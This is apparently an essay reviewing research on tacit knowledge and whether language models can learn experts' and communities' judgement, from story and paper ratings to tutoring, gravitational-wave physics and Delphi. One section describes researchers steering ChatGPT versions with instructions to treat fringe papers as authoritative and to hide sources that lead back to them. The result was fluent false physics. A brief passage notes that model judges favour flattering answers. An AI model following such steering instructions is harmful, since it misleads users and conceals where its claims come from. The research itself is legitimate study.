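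Votes would be an imperfect record of taste even without this effect. People vote for what they happen to see, and they see more of what others have already voted for. Spangher and colleagues mention experiments in which people judged the same works differently depending on what they knew of others' choices. Citations have a similar weakness, since a paper can be cited because its topic became fashionable. The features that the researchers found to predict citations agreed only loosely with those that predicted a conference's honours (a rank correlation of 0.47).

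### Could better criteria close the gap?

A gap might also mean that nobody had yet thought of the right criteria. On the stories, increasing the number of criteria from 8 to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and the curve had almost flattened by then. To estimate what was still missing, the researchers borrowed a method that ecologists use to count species they have not caught. If a fraction *μ* of the latest proposals are new, and the search so far has improved the score by *G*, then

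remaining gain ≤ *G* × *μ* / (1 − *μ*)

For the stories, *G* was 0.015 and *μ* was 0.367, so the remaining gain should be at most 0.009. But when the researchers added criteria from three other published methods, the score rose by 0.038, more than four times that limit. They also tested the formula by stopping earlier searches partway and checking whether the later gains stayed within it. They report 30 successes out of 30 in the main text, but the detailed results in the appendix show only 18, with most of the failures early in a search.

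They sensibly included the extra criteria in a stricter comparison. Averaged over 13 tasks, the unstated share fell from 38% to 21%. It disappeared for the most-read news articles and almost disappeared for one of the legal tasks, but a gap of 0.080 remained for the stories. Adding these criteria and also removing the surface cues would put the stated share for stories at nearly 90%, though doing both probably overcorrects.

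The criteria might also have been good but poorly applied by the judge. The researchers tried judges of different sizes from several companies and rewrote the instructions to suit each. The largest improvement was about 0.05, in peer review, which still left the criteria at 0.694 against the full model's 0.777. More elaborate ways of combining the scores made no difference. A weak judge is therefore unlikely to explain the larger gaps. However, nobody working in these fields wrote a rubric for the study. An experienced fiction editor might have named something that the automatic search missed, though Polanyi would predict that she couldn't put it into words.

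In the five tasks where the researchers could check, the full model's advantage was no larger for texts published before its original training ended than for later ones. This suggests that the advantage did not come from remembering popular texts from that training.

They also tested whether the unstated part of a community's taste lasts, which bears on transfer as well as match. They trained the full model on papers submitted to a conference up to 2024 and tested it on papers from 2025. It kept nearly all its advantage over the criteria, 0.144 compared with 0.156 for a model trained on every year. When they trained it on jokes posted up to 2018 and tested it on jokes from the next two years, the advantage shrank from 0.060 to 0.007. The criteria predicted the later jokes about as well as before, so most of what the model had learned about jokes beyond the criteria was specific to its time.

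### What the criteria leave out

Two people read texts that scored highly under the full model but not under the criteria, and described what the texts had in common. Many were clearly written, made reasonable claims or ended with a twist. Others stood out for a new concept, approach or style. The readers could spot these qualities but often struggled to describe them further.

Novelty is difficult to judge for a judge that reads one text at a time. When the researchers asked the judge whether each joke relied on an easy or overused move, it flagged 99% of them. It had no other jokes in view for comparison. A judge can recognise a claim of novelty, since authors put the word "novel" in their abstracts, but the criteria tended to give that claim too much weight.

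Knowledge of a field's output helps predict citations. Telling the predictor how the most similar papers had fared, without adding any new criteria, closed 46% of the gap. That fits Fleck's and Kuhn's accounts of training. The same addition did nothing for jokes and little for stories, so such knowledge does not explain the gap in every task.

The criteria also leave out some of the ways qualities combine. On the maths forum, the criteria favoured complete derivations, but people sometimes preferred a hint that left the rest to them. Hints made up 60% of the upvoted answers that the criteria had underrated, compared with 20% of similar answers that both predictors had rated well. But among answers without many votes, hints were more common where both predictors were right. "Give a hint" is therefore no better as a rule than "give a full derivation", and a good answerer has to sense which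 one a particular question calls for.

Another experiment suggests that the part of the stories' appeal missing from the written criteria can be put into words. A language model that had not seen the votes described each story in about 60 words, and the researchers trained a new model on these descriptions instead of the stories. With all the data, it reached 0.771, compared with 0.802 for a model trained on the stories themselves. The descriptions therefore preserved 77% of the story-trained model's advantage over the written criteria. In a smaller test, removing all evaluative language from the descriptions made little difference.

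So most of what the full model responds to in a story is still present in a plain summary, without the author's rhythm or choice of words. Nobody has stated how to get from such a summary to a verdict. The mourners were in a similar position. Any of them could have written down who said what to the widow, and when, but none could have given a newcomer a rule for judging it.

### Crowds and curators

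The gap between what could be learned and what could be put into words tended to be larger when more people took part in a judgement, with a rank correlation of 0.46 across the 28 tasks that had a full model. Spangher and colleagues connect this with Collins's idea that collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group. In fiction, written criteria accounted for everything predictable about a best-of list that editors had chosen, but for only 57% of what was predictable about readers' votes.

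The correlation explains only about 15% of the differences between tasks. It also largely reflects differences in who does the judging, as the researchers say in an appendix. Editors and prize committees are usually small groups who may have to defend their choice, so they have a reason to prefer qualities they can name. Crowds vote, which produces the effects of timing and popularity already described. In tasks that depend on votes or citations, the number of people taking part is tied to the verdict, since a popular story is by definition one that many people voted for.

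Collins's idea doesn't clearly predict this correlation anyway, because he holds that even a single person draws on collective knowledge whenever she judges by her group's standards. The aunt who takes the cousin aside is judging alone, but her knowledge of funerals is as collective as a vote. A better test would keep the number of judges fixed and vary how much the standard depends on taking part in a group's life.

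A crowd's judgements can seem hard to put into words partly because the communities within it disagree. Spangher and colleagues predicted which posts moderators would remove from four Reddit forums about books, television and horror stories. With one set of weights for all four forums, the written criteria scored only 0.606, far below the full model's 0.889. With separate weights for each forum, the same criteria scored between 0.696 and 0.837. The moderators' standards were much easier to state than they had seemed, but moderators in different forums weighed them differently. Similar divisions by genre, subject or government agency didn't help in eight other tasks, so such disagreement can't explain the gap between written criteria and full models in general. The Reddit result does support Turner's warning that an average can hide differences in what people judge by.

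### Choosing by the stated criteria

If developers train a model against a rubric, the rubric's omissions affect what the model writes. To see how much this might matter, Spangher and colleagues first took groups of human texts from which people had made a choice, such as several answers to one question, and had the full model and the written criteria each pick a winner. When only one of them matched the people's choice, it was more often the full model: about 1.5 times as often as the criteria for stories, twice as often for conference acceptance and more than four times as often for citations. The full model did better in 13 of 16 tasks.

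They then tried texts written by machines. For each prompt, three language models wrote 18 responses under various instructions, and the two predictors ranked these, along with some human stories where available. The full model's top-ranked text came, on average, about 70% of the way up the criteria's ranking, while the criteria's top-ranked text came only about 60% of the way up the full model's. Choosing by the stated criteria therefore lost more on the full model's ranking than choosing by the full model lost on the criteria's. Spangher and colleagues compare this with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it.

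One prompt asked for a story about a necromancer. The criteria-based predictor's top-ranked story was a scene between a master and an apprentice, half of it dialogue, which scored full marks for rising tension and payoff and zero for voice. The full model's top-ranked story was a first-person account with no dialogue that began by dismissing "grand gestures". That story scored full marks for voice and zero for rising tension and payoff. Each predictor ranked the other's top story around tenth out of 22.

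Voice was one of the criteria, so the loss came from how much weight it got, not from its omission. The experiment is also inherently asymmetric, because the full model can use everything the criteria describe as well as what it alone has learned. The researchers didn't ask people which machine-written stories they preferred, or train a model against either predictor. The results from human texts are better evidence that choosing by a rubric loses something. How much a model would lose by training on one is still unknown.

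Spangher and colleagues show that a model can learn to predict verdicts better from examples than from the criteria available so far. They do not claim that this gap is tacit knowledge, an explanation they reached by eliminating others, because they could not fully rule out several of those, especially timing, popularity and criteria that nobody has found. For conference papers, some of the model's ability to predict verdicts from examples carried over to the following year.

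### Having a machine explain the experts

If a model can learn from experts' choices, perhaps it can also tell people what the experts are doing. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested this with maths tutoring in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*. They used written conversations between tutors and children in the first five years of school, each ending with a child's mistake. In one, Mike has four cookies and eats three, and the child says Mike has ten left. The novice tutor called this a good try and awarded a point for responding. An expert suggested drawing four cookies and erasing the three that Mike ate.

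Other researchers had earlier interviewed four expert tutors and turned their answers into a three-step framework, in which the tutor identifies the type of error, chooses a strategy and decides what the strategy is for, with a menu of options at each step. Cho and colleagues instead gave the language model GPT-4o 320 of the conversations, with both the novice's and the expert's reply to each, and asked it to extract the experts' thinking. It produced eight steps, in which the tutor identifies the mistake, acknowledges the child's effort, clarifies the concept, asks probing questions, offers an example, encourages another attempt, checks understanding and ends with praise.

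The researchers then recruited people with no experience of tutoring maths and divided them into five groups. Everyone saw three example conversations with experts' replies, and four of the groups also received some form of guidance. Each person then replied to five new mistakes. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring. The table shows how far the novices' average score fell below the experts', after statistical adjustment.

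| Guidance | Gap to the experts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Framework from interviews with experts | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's steps, written without seeing conversations | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's steps from conversations, limited to three | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o's steps from conversations, no limit | −0.09 |

Novices scored about 0.9 points higher with the eight steps than without guidance, and about 0.5 points higher than with the experts' own framework. Their average with the eight steps was slightly above the experts' average, but the uncertainty is too large to say that they did as well as the experts.

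The advantage over the experts' framework was almost entirely in caring (0.82 points), with no significant difference in usefulness. About 60% of the replies from people with the eight steps began with a phrase such as "Great job" or "Good try", compared with about 40% from people whose steps GPT-4o had written without seeing any conversations. Cho and colleagues suggest that it helped to put encouragement near the top of the list, as something definite to do first.

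The experts may already have been able to say this, however. Their framework included "Encourage the student" and "Motivate the student" in a long list of options. Such a list may help a researcher classify tutors' decisions, but it gives a beginner little idea of how to start a sentence. Many teaching guides also recommend praising effort. When GPT-4o wrote the replies itself, its overall scores with general tips from two teaching centres did not differ significantly from its scores with the eight steps. The steps, which came from the conversations, led to more useful replies, while the tips led to replies that were at least as caring. In Collins's terms, much of what the eight steps told the novices was relational tacit knowledge at most, since people could easily state it and often had.

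In the cookie example, the expert and the novice both praised the child, but the expert did better by thinking of a picture that this child could use. The eight steps include offering an example or analogy, but the tutor has to choose a good one herself.

The scores also need some caution because language models acting as judges have tended to favour flattering answers. GPT-4o rated its own guided replies about 0.7 points higher than the experts' replies. Cho and colleagues checked its scores against those of eight experienced tutors, who rated 40 replies. GPT-4o and the tutors ranked the replies quite similarly on caring (a correlation of 0.79) and less similarly on usefulness (0.54). The extra warmth was probably real, but nobody measured whether any child learned more.

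The conversations do seem to have contributed something. When GPT-4o used the steps to write replies, steps it had derived from only one to three conversations gave unstable results, and steps derived from more conversations did better. The steps also beat the experts' framework in that test when two newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, carried out the whole procedure. An older and weaker model, Claude 3 Haiku, produced steps that did not help.

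### Recovering knowledge or constructing an explanation

Cho and colleagues describe their method as uncovering tacit knowledge, which suggests that the eight steps were already in the experts' heads. Turner (2012), in *Making the Tacit Explicit*, disagrees with this view. He argues that people who articulate tacit knowledge construct an explanation on the spot to help a particular audience make an inference it has missed, rather than retrieving sentences they already had. In his view, they can do this because they have a capacity to understand other people that doesn't depend on concepts.

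Suppose three people ask the aunt what was wrong with the cousin's remark. She might tell a child not to talk about money at funerals. She might explain to the visitor from abroad that old friends here tease the dead in public, but that nobody brings up a debt with the widow in private. To the friend who made the joke, she might say only, "He meant it." Each answer addresses what that listener didn't know, and wouldn't be suitable for the other two. It is hard to say which of these sentences, if any, was in her head before she was asked.

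The tutoring results fit Turner's account quite well. The experts gave their explanations to researchers, who wanted a model of how tutors make decisions, while the novices needed to know what to type. GPT-4o turned the same conversations into three steps or eight, depending on its instructions, and the two versions affected their readers differently. We can ask which version helped the novices, but it makes little sense to ask which one the experts already had. A different version might help tutors who already praise every child but need help choosing a picture.

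But an explanation that someone constructs for an audience can still be true or false about the expert. The explanation of the laser's short lead came only after the lasers worked, but it was correct. Researchers could also check whether the tutoring steps describe how experts work. If experts acknowledge effort because it keeps children trying, they should do so more often when a child is discouraged than when he is guessing carelessly. Cho and colleagues instead tested whether the steps improved other people's replies. Advice can help a beginner even if no expert works that way. The Dreyfus brothers, for example, thought that novices start with rules that experts leave behind.

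If articulation is always for somebody, as Turner's account holds, then how much of a community's taste people can put into words depends on the audience. Spangher and colleagues gave the same 24 criteria for conference papers to two versions of one language model. The version with only basic training reached an AUC of 0.559, and the version trained further to follow instructions reached 0.663. When the basic version used the criteria, it could not reliably tell a real abstract from a jumble of words, so it could make little use of them. People differ less drastically, but a reviewer with twenty years in a field will also get more from "compares with appropriate baselines" than a student in her first week.

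## Must a machine take part in a community's life to judge as its members do?

The reviewer who gets so much from a few words about baselines has spent a good part of her twenty years talking to colleagues, in laboratories, at conferences and over lunch. She has heard which results people trust and whose enthusiasm they discount. Collins argues that much of her judgement comes from this talk, so a machine that learns only from what her field writes down misses a large part of it. (He has argued along similar lines that language models lack a moral compass.)

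### Actions that depend on the setting

Collins and the philosopher Martin Kusch distinguish actions that people can repeat the same way anywhere from actions that have to change with the social setting. A salute is the first kind, which they call mimeomorphic, so a machine that copies the arm movement has reproduced the salute. A greeting is the second kind, which they call polimorphic, spelled to allude to the Greek *polis*, or community. A man arriving at the funeral might embrace the widow, nod to the undertaker and slap an old schoolfriend on the back. If he slapped all three on the back, people might think he was joking, hostile, mad or foreign, the possibilities Collins and Thorne list. Tactful remarks are polimorphic too, since the friend and the cousin used the same words.

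*The science of artificial intelligence and its critics* (Collins, 2021) gives a smaller example. A woman who is 69 inches tall multiplies 69 by 2.54 on a calculator to get her height in centimetres, and it shows 175.26. She tells people she is 175 centimetres tall, because a person's height changes by more than a tenth of a millimetre between breaths. Collins calls this "repair". People also repair one another's mumbled sentences, and they hardly notice doing it, so they credit the calculator with a skill they supplied themselves.

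A current language model would also round the height. It could handle, too, the sentence that Collins used in the same article to show how much machines still had to learn: "The trophy would not fit the suitcase because it was too small." Translating this into French requires knowing that "it" is the suitcase, because the French pronoun takes the noun's gender. Collins acknowledged that machines were already solving about 90% of such puzzles, but he thought they could not solve many similar ones.

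He argues more generally that what counts as the right thing to do keeps changing, and that members of a group keep up largely by talking to one another. The family probably came round to the brother's view of the cousin through conversations in kitchens and on the telephone, while an outsider would have seen only the thank-you cards. Turner doubts that a group holds knowledge beyond its members' habits, but even he could accept that a learner who can't hear these conversations has less to learn from. It is hard to know how much of what people settle in conversation reaches the written record, and how soon.

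### A paper that physicists set aside

Collins's best evidence comes from gravitational-wave physics, a field he has followed since 1972. Gravitational waves are tiny ripples in space and time. Physicists look for them with interferometers, which compare laser beams that have travelled through evacuated tubes. Late in 2010, a university physicist sent Collins a paper he had published, arguing that these instruments could never work because the effect would appear only if the light passed through a material instead of a vacuum. If he was right, a billion-dollar effort could never have succeeded. Collins gives him the pseudonym John Clapham in *Rejecting knowledge claims*.

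Collins sent the paper to a dozen physicists in the field and asked what they would do with it. Ten replied, and none intended to study it further, although one called it professionally done. Eight had never heard of the journal, and nine had never heard of the author.

Only one physicist said he could reject the paper on purely technical grounds, and he relied on calculations he had done years earlier. Four of the physicists pointed out that the author mostly cited himself and a few obscure journals. One of them said the paper came from "planet [Clapham]". Another noticed that the same few people wrote much of the journal. Several recognised an attack on relativity and thought such attacks had been given their chance long ago. One found the style of the abstract "completely nutty". They were also short of time, and one had about 800 papers waiting in a folder, all of which looked worth reading.

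Collins then asked whether outsiders could have used the same signs. An outsider may never have heard of the journal either, but she can't conclude anything from that unless she knows which journals she should have heard of. After decades among these physicists, Collins himself could use only one sign, that attacks on relativity were out of date. An experienced physicist from another field searched for the author online and found no obvious warning.

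The physicists seem to have judged well, since interferometers detected a gravitational wave in 2015. But the case is weaker evidence for the importance of talk than Collins and Thorne suggest. The physicists put most of their criteria into words in an email, although Collins and Thorne call those criteria almost entirely tacit. Much of the evidence was also in writing. The journal's website carried a declaration against "censorship" by referees. The preprint server arXiv, where physicists post papers before publication, had placed the author's latest 40 papers in a category called "general physics", which physicists take less seriously than the others. Somebody had complained online that this category was "the bottom of the pile". A machine could therefore learn from the public traces left by the community's judgement of Clapham.

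A second example is harder to answer. Joseph Weber, whose early claims to have detected gravitational waves started the field, published a paper in 1996 reporting a link between his claimed detections and gamma-ray bursts. In *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics*, Collins (2016) recalls asking around the community and finding no one else who had read it. Weber's credibility had fallen so low that physicists ignored the paper, though it looked respectable. When Collins and his colleagues checked in 2015, arXiv's screening program still accepted it without difficulty.

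That program was much cruder than a current language model, which could also have learned about Weber's reputation from later books, including Collins's own. In 1996, a system that depended on published work would have had far less evidence of it. The written record eventually reflects what a community thinks of its members, so a system that learns from it is at the greatest disadvantage when opinion has changed recently.

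### Fluency without practice

Collins learned to join in these physicists' conversations although he couldn't do their calculations or help build their apparatus. He calls this ability interactional expertise, which means being fluent in the language of a field without being able to practise it. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) illustrates it with an argument Collins had in 2000 with Barry Barish, who directed the American detector project LIGO. Barish said that a 40-metre prototype had already shown that noise would not be a serious problem, because the full-sized instrument only had to be a hundred times longer. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, which the larger instrument would need to get enough light. It had not, and Barish agreed that a new arrangement could bring new noise, though he thought it would be a matter of engineering. A reader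 who had followed a clear explanation of the instrument would probably not have thought to ask that question.

Collins tested this kind of fluency with the imitation game, the parlour game on which Alan Turing based his test for machines. A gravitational-wave physicist put seven technical questions to Collins and to another physicist in the field. Nine others read the answers and tried to identify the real physicist. Seven couldn't decide, and two chose Collins.

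In 2015, Collins tried again with eight new questions and more people. Each answer earned between 1 and 4 points, so the highest possible score was 32.

| Who answered | Marked by gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by social scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 20 |
| Astronomers in the same department | 19 | 17 |
| Social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 19 |

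The specialists' marks clearly distinguished their own group and Collins from everyone else, including astronomers who worked nearby. The social scientists in the last column gave all four groups similar marks. This suggests that asking lay people whether a machine's answers sound right may be a poor test of its expertise.

These games involved very few people, and Collins is an unusual case. The first game also excluded mathematics and personal questions, and the organisers edited the answers to remove obvious signs of style. But larger games with other groups support the same conclusion. Blind people pretending to be sighted do much better than sighted people pretending to be blind, presumably because blind people spend their lives among sighted people's talk and the reverse is seldom true. Collins and Evans had expected the games with blind people to show the limits of learning from language,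 and were surprised when they didn't. They proposed, as a bold conjecture, that someone with enough exposure to how a field's practitioners talk could match them in any test that uses only language. They now think the conjecture needs some modification for conditions that affect early brain development.

Interactional expertise seems to help those who think a machine can learn to judge from language. Collins used the idea against Dreyfus, who held that a machine would need a humanlike body. Wittgenstein had said that we could not understand a talking lion, but Collins replied that a lion cub able to hold conversations could grow up among people and learn to recognise chairs, even though its knees don't bend the right way for sitting on one. He also agreed with Lenat, the founder of Cyc, about Madeleine, a woman described by the neurologist Oliver Sacks who had been almost totally disabled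 from birth but spoke fluently. An individual can learn a group's language without sharing its activities, although the group does need bodies, because without people who play tennis there would be no talk of tennis to learn from.

Collins thus no longer objects that machines lack a human body or that they do not do what people do. He even regards the prejudices they pick up from the internet as a triumph of sorts, as evidence that machines can be socialised. But he still claims that a learner has to take part in the conversation. On his scale of expertise, someone who has only read a field's technical papers ranks below someone with interactional expertise. In conversation, a learner can try out a remark and hear what is wrong with it. She can also keep up with changes in the field. Collins found that his own expertise faded when he saw less of the physicists.

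In his second game, for example, one question asked why engineers might build a detector underground. Collins's answer stressed the gravitational pull of air as the wind changes its density, and he thought the physicists had got this question wrong. In fact, physicists in the field had changed their minds over the previous ten years and now worried mainly about ripples in the ground. Collins had missed the change because he mixed less with the community than before. But the newer view was in a 2011 review article, which he quotes, so he could have learned it by reading, and so could a machine.

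Collins found it much harder to make up for no longer knowing the people. When the first signal arrived in September 2015, he saved emails from 45 physicists over two days and knew only about 20 of them. A few years earlier he would have known about 40. When he didn't know the sender, he often couldn't tell how seriously to take an argument. He once told a physicist that a colleague's argument seemed weird, and the physicist agreed but added that it was less weird considering who had made it. Collins could not have learned that from the email itself, and physicists would be unlikely to publish it.

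### The car and the goat

Collins and Thorne apply this argument to language models. They claim that models fail on kinds of question that nobody has written about, and that much of the models' apparent progress comes from people writing more. Their main evidence is a variant of the Monty Hall problem. In the standard version, one of three boxes holds a car and the other two hold goats. A contestant chooses box A. The host, who knows where the car is, opens box C to reveal a goat and offers to let her switch to box B. She should switch, because A still has a one-in-three chance of holding the car, so B has a two-in-three chance.

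In 2023, Colin Fraser asked ChatGPT about a version of the Monty Hall problem in which the doors were made of glass. ChatGPT recommended switching, although the contestant could have seen where the car was. Later versions of ChatGPT got this right. Collins and Thorne think the model picked up the answer from online discussion of Fraser's puzzle, or that someone at OpenAI added it by hand.

Collins and Thorne made up a newer version to see what models would do with it. A few survivors of an apocalypse play the game, the contestant chooses box A, the host shows a goat in box C, and she must decide whether to switch. In late April 2025, all 20 models they asked told her to switch to B. Seven mentioned the apocalypse, but only to dismiss it or set the scene, and none of the 20 considered that a survivor might rather have a goat. Collins and Thorne also asked people and kept ten of their replies,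 all of which raised that possibility. Someone who wants a goat should stay with A, which has a two-in-three chance of holding one. One person suggested taking the goat in the open box instead.

Collins and Thorne discarded four of the original 14 human replies, two because they gave no explanation and two because they got caught up in disputing the original solution. Leaving these out makes the human result look more uniform than it was. But even if all four had missed the point about the goat, ten of the 14 people would still have noticed it, compared with none of the 20 models. Six of the models came from OpenAI and four from Google, so the 20 were not independent cases, but the others came from eight other companies and gave the same answer.

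A more serious problem is that the people had help. Collins and Thorne explained the original puzzle and its solution to them before asking the version with an apocalypse. Someone who has just heard the answer to the original is likely to wonder why the apocalypse was added. The models apparently received only the new version, which looks like a familiar puzzle with some extra detail. A sense that people don't mention an apocalypse for no reason is also tacit judgement, and the models didn't show it. But we can't tell how many people would have shown it without the introduction.

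The experiment also used only one wording, which didn't state what the contestant wanted. It was understandable to assume she wanted the car, and one of the ten people said the usual answer still held if she did. Two of the ten thought the remaining boxes were equally likely to hold a goat, so they noticed the change in values but got the odds wrong.

Collins had earlier tried a variant in which the doors were solid but the goats had defecated on their way into the boxes. ChatGPT handled it perfectly. Probably no one had written about this version before, and Collins and Thorne admit that the success is a puzzle. It is about as strong evidence against their explanation as the apocalypse example is for it.

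The models in the test are now more than a year and a half old. Asking current models the same question would not settle the dispute, because Collins and Thorne predicted that models would learn the right response once people had discussed their article, published in April 2026. A better test would use dozens of fresh variants and give people and models the same introduction. For example, the game could take place on a desert island, with a grand piano in one box and drinking water in the other two. If Collins and Thorne are right, models should fail on most new variants until somebody writes about them, but if models can transfer what they have learned, they should handle most variants the first time they see them.

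### Easy questions and new theorems

Humanity's First Exam is a more recent test of easy questions. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* describes 544 everyday questions with text or images, covering 20 basic abilities. In one, the model sees a neon sign and must name the colour of the third letter of each word. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average was 86% when they had to be right consistently, over repeated tries and close variants of each question.

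Models therefore still get some things wrong that people find easy, which fits Collins and Thorne's general picture. But visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and a model that mistakes the colour of a letter hasn't missed anything about social life. The lower figure for consistency also suggests that many of the mistakes were lapses. If a model knew the answers to most questions and lacked what it needed for the rest, asking again would hardly change its score. But a model with an independent 3% chance of a lapse on each try would get all five tries right only about 86% of the time.

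Some of the drop may come from the variants. Collins and Thorne describe a failure they call overshadowing, in which a model misses a small change to a problem because the original is so widely discussed. Asked about a dead cat placed in a box with a radioactive isotope, GPT-4o gave the cat a 50% chance of being alive, as in Schrödinger's thought experiment. The 86% figure combines repeated tries with variants, so it doesn't show how common such failures still are.

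Mathematics provides a more direct test of whether models fail when the written record doesn't contain the answer. In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. The exponent describes how quickly the work of multiplying two square tables of numbers grows as the tables get larger. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, notes that decades of work had lowered the best known upper bound to about 2.37 and that many researchers expected the answer to be 2. A system that could only repeat what researchers had already written would have had no reason to arrive at 9/4.

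A month earlier, an internal model at Anthropic had found, with no human input, the core of a new algorithm for 3-SAT, a standard problem in logic. The algorithm, presented in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026), refutes the hypothesis that 3-SAT needs exponential time, which many other results in computer science had assumed. People had written a great deal about both problems, but nobody had written down the solutions. If Collins and Thorne mean that models cannot go beyond what people have written, these results show they are wrong.

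They would probably reply that mathematics is a special case. They use the term "hypernormal science" for fields, such as molecular biology, in which researchers agree so completely about assumptions and procedures that progress consists of solving set puzzles. They see no reason why machines that can win games with fixed rules should not contribute to such a field. Whether a proof is correct also depends on fixed rules, so a program can check it without relying on mathematicians' opinions.

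This reply has some force, but it doesn't fit the mathematics very well. Collins and Thorne describe hypernormal research as limited by time and resources, not by a need for creativity. That is an odd way to describe problems that mathematicians and computer scientists had failed to solve for decades. They also say that wherever computers generate new knowledge, the field must be close to hypernormal. If a machine's success is enough to show that a field has fixed rules, no success could count against their view.

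We can avoid this circularity by asking beforehand whether a fixed procedure can determine which answers are correct. Such a procedure can check a proof but not the tact of a condolence letter, so the new theorems are weak evidence that a machine can learn tact. They do show that a system that learns from past writing can produce something people haven't already written.

### A model told what to believe

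Collins also returned to fringe physics in *Large language models eroding science understanding* (Collins, Grote and colleagues, 2026), written with colleagues who include two professors of physics. The team made two special versions of ChatGPT, one for gravitational waves and one for the fine-structure constant, which measures the strength of electromagnetism. They gave each version ten papers from viXra, a server for alternative views. They told it to treat these papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream work, and not to give references that would lead back to viXra. They didn't retrain the underlying model, GPT-5.1, and choosing the papers took only about ten hours per topic.

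The physicists marked the answers out of ten for correctness. On six questions about gravitational waves, the ordinary model averaged 7.9 and the steered version 1.4. In the steered version's answers, LIGO had detected signals, but they were not ripples in spacetime. These answers were so fluent that the researchers who weren't physicists could not have spotted the errors without help.

This is good evidence that someone with no special access can turn a model into a persuasive advocate of fringe science. It is much weaker evidence that models can't recognise fringe science, because the steered version was following instructions. A physicist paid to defend Clapham could do the same. The ordinary model, which had taken no part in the physicists' conversations, gave largely correct answers. For example, it dismissed the supposed link between the fine-structure constant and the golden ratio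 as a coincidence. Collins and colleagues point out that mainstream views dominate online material on technical subjects, so the written record is usually enough on established questions.

They also tried something closer to a test of judgement, asking several models to write a paper for a leading physics journal reporting that LIGO had detected a black hole of 1,000 solar masses merging with a neutron star of 10 solar masses. Only one or two models pointed out that a neutron star cannot be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses. None pointed out that the signal from such a large black hole would be too low in frequency for LIGO to detect. The models were asked to write the paper, not to assess the claim, so some may have gone along with a premise they would have rejected if asked about it. Still, a colleague who knew the field would have objected before starting to write.

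To compare a model's judgement with that of the physicists who set Clapham's paper aside, researchers would have to give it recent papers of both kinds without telling it what to believe. They could then ask it which ones deserved a specialist's time. The set would also need some eccentric papers that physicists took seriously. Weber's earlier ideas got a hearing because of his reputation, and several of the physicists in Collins's survey knew they might be ignoring an unknown Einstein.

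### Joining the conversation

Collins doesn't think machines are permanently excluded. In 2021, he wrote that he would be delighted to accept that a machine had simulated human intelligence if it passed a sufficiently demanding test of conversation. Collins and Thorne now think models are close to handling speech well enough to learn from it. They imagine placing one among gravitational-wave physicists, where it could learn to understand the field from their talk, as Collins did.

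Collins and Thorne expect that the model would still lack something. Physicists learn general physics before they specialise, and the model would not have that training, which Collins never had either. People also meet a culture in a certain order, through family, school and work, while a model's training text is a haphazard mixture. They also think it would be dangerous to let models learn from everyone's speech without restriction, because expert groups protect their discussions by controlling who takes part, and a model trained on everyone's speech would have no such protection.

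These are reasons to choose carefully which conversations a model is given, but they don't show that it couldn't learn from them. The physicists would have to agree to let it listen, and they might be less frank about one another with a machine in the room. If they did agree, researchers could run an experiment that would be impossible with apprentices. They could give one copy of a model only the field's papers and another copy the papers and two years of the field's meetings, then test which better predicted what the physicists would bother to read next.

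## Can moral judgement be learned from human data?

Five years after physicists set Clapham's paper aside, an interferometer detected a wave and showed that they had been right, but no instrument will ever show whether the cousin's remark to the widow was cruel. People rely on unstated standards in moral judgement at least as much as in physics, but they also disagree about which moral verdicts are correct. A machine that learns from those verdicts is therefore learning from examples whose correct answers are in dispute.

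### Words that describe and judge

Someone who calls an act cruel is both describing and condemning it. Philosophers call words that both describe and evaluate "thick", following Bernard Williams in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). "Tactful" and "petty" are other examples. "Good" and "wrong" are "thin" because they evaluate an act without describing it in much detail.

Defining cruelty as causing needless suffering helps only people who can already tell which suffering counts as needless, just as the rubric for funerals needed a grader who knew how much is too much. A vet who amputates a dog's leg causes suffering, and whether it was needless depends partly on whether the dog's life was worth prolonging. A teacher can be cruel by reading a pupil's worst sentence to the class in a pleasant voice, and a sister by leaving letters unanswered for years.

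In *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981), John McDowell doubted that anyone could split a thick word such as "cruel" into a neutral description and an attitude of disapproval. If they could, an outsider who didn't understand why people object to cruelty could learn the description and use it to pick out cruel acts, including new ones. McDowell thought the acts might have nothing in common that such an outsider could see. If he was right, a machine in the outsider's position would classify familiar cases correctly but misjudge new ones.

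Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) that people learn moral words from a limited number of examples and then largely agree about new cases. They argued that this agreement would be inexplicable unless the cases shared a pattern that could in principle be described, even if it is too complicated for anyone to state. A neural network can learn patterns of that sort. McDowell's defenders can answer that children find the pattern because they already react to the same things as their parents, for example by wincing. A language model doesn't wince, but it has been trained on many descriptions of such reactions, and only experiments can show whether that is enough for it to learn the pattern.

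### The Delphi experiment

The best-known attempt to teach a machine everyday morality from examples is Delphi, which researchers in Seattle put online in October 2021. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (*Can Machines Learn Morality?*, 2021) took a language model that already answered common-sense questions and trained it on 1.7 million moral verdicts, which they assembled from five existing collections. One of the five, according to *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022), contains 292,000 rules of thumb about more than 104,000 everyday situations. Three drew heavily on "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers who was in the wrong.

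A user typed in a situation, and Delphi returned a short verdict. The table paraphrases some of the examples that Jiang and colleagues give.

| Situation | Delphi's verdict |
|---|---|
| Killing a bear | Wrong |
| Killing a bear to save a child | Okay |
| Killing a bear to please a child | Wrong |
| Not answering when your parents ring | Rude |
| Not answering when they ring, if they once abandoned you | Okay |
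| Cutting the grass late in the evening | Rude |
| Cutting it at that hour in a remote spot | Okay |
| Cutting it with a mower stolen from next door | Rude |

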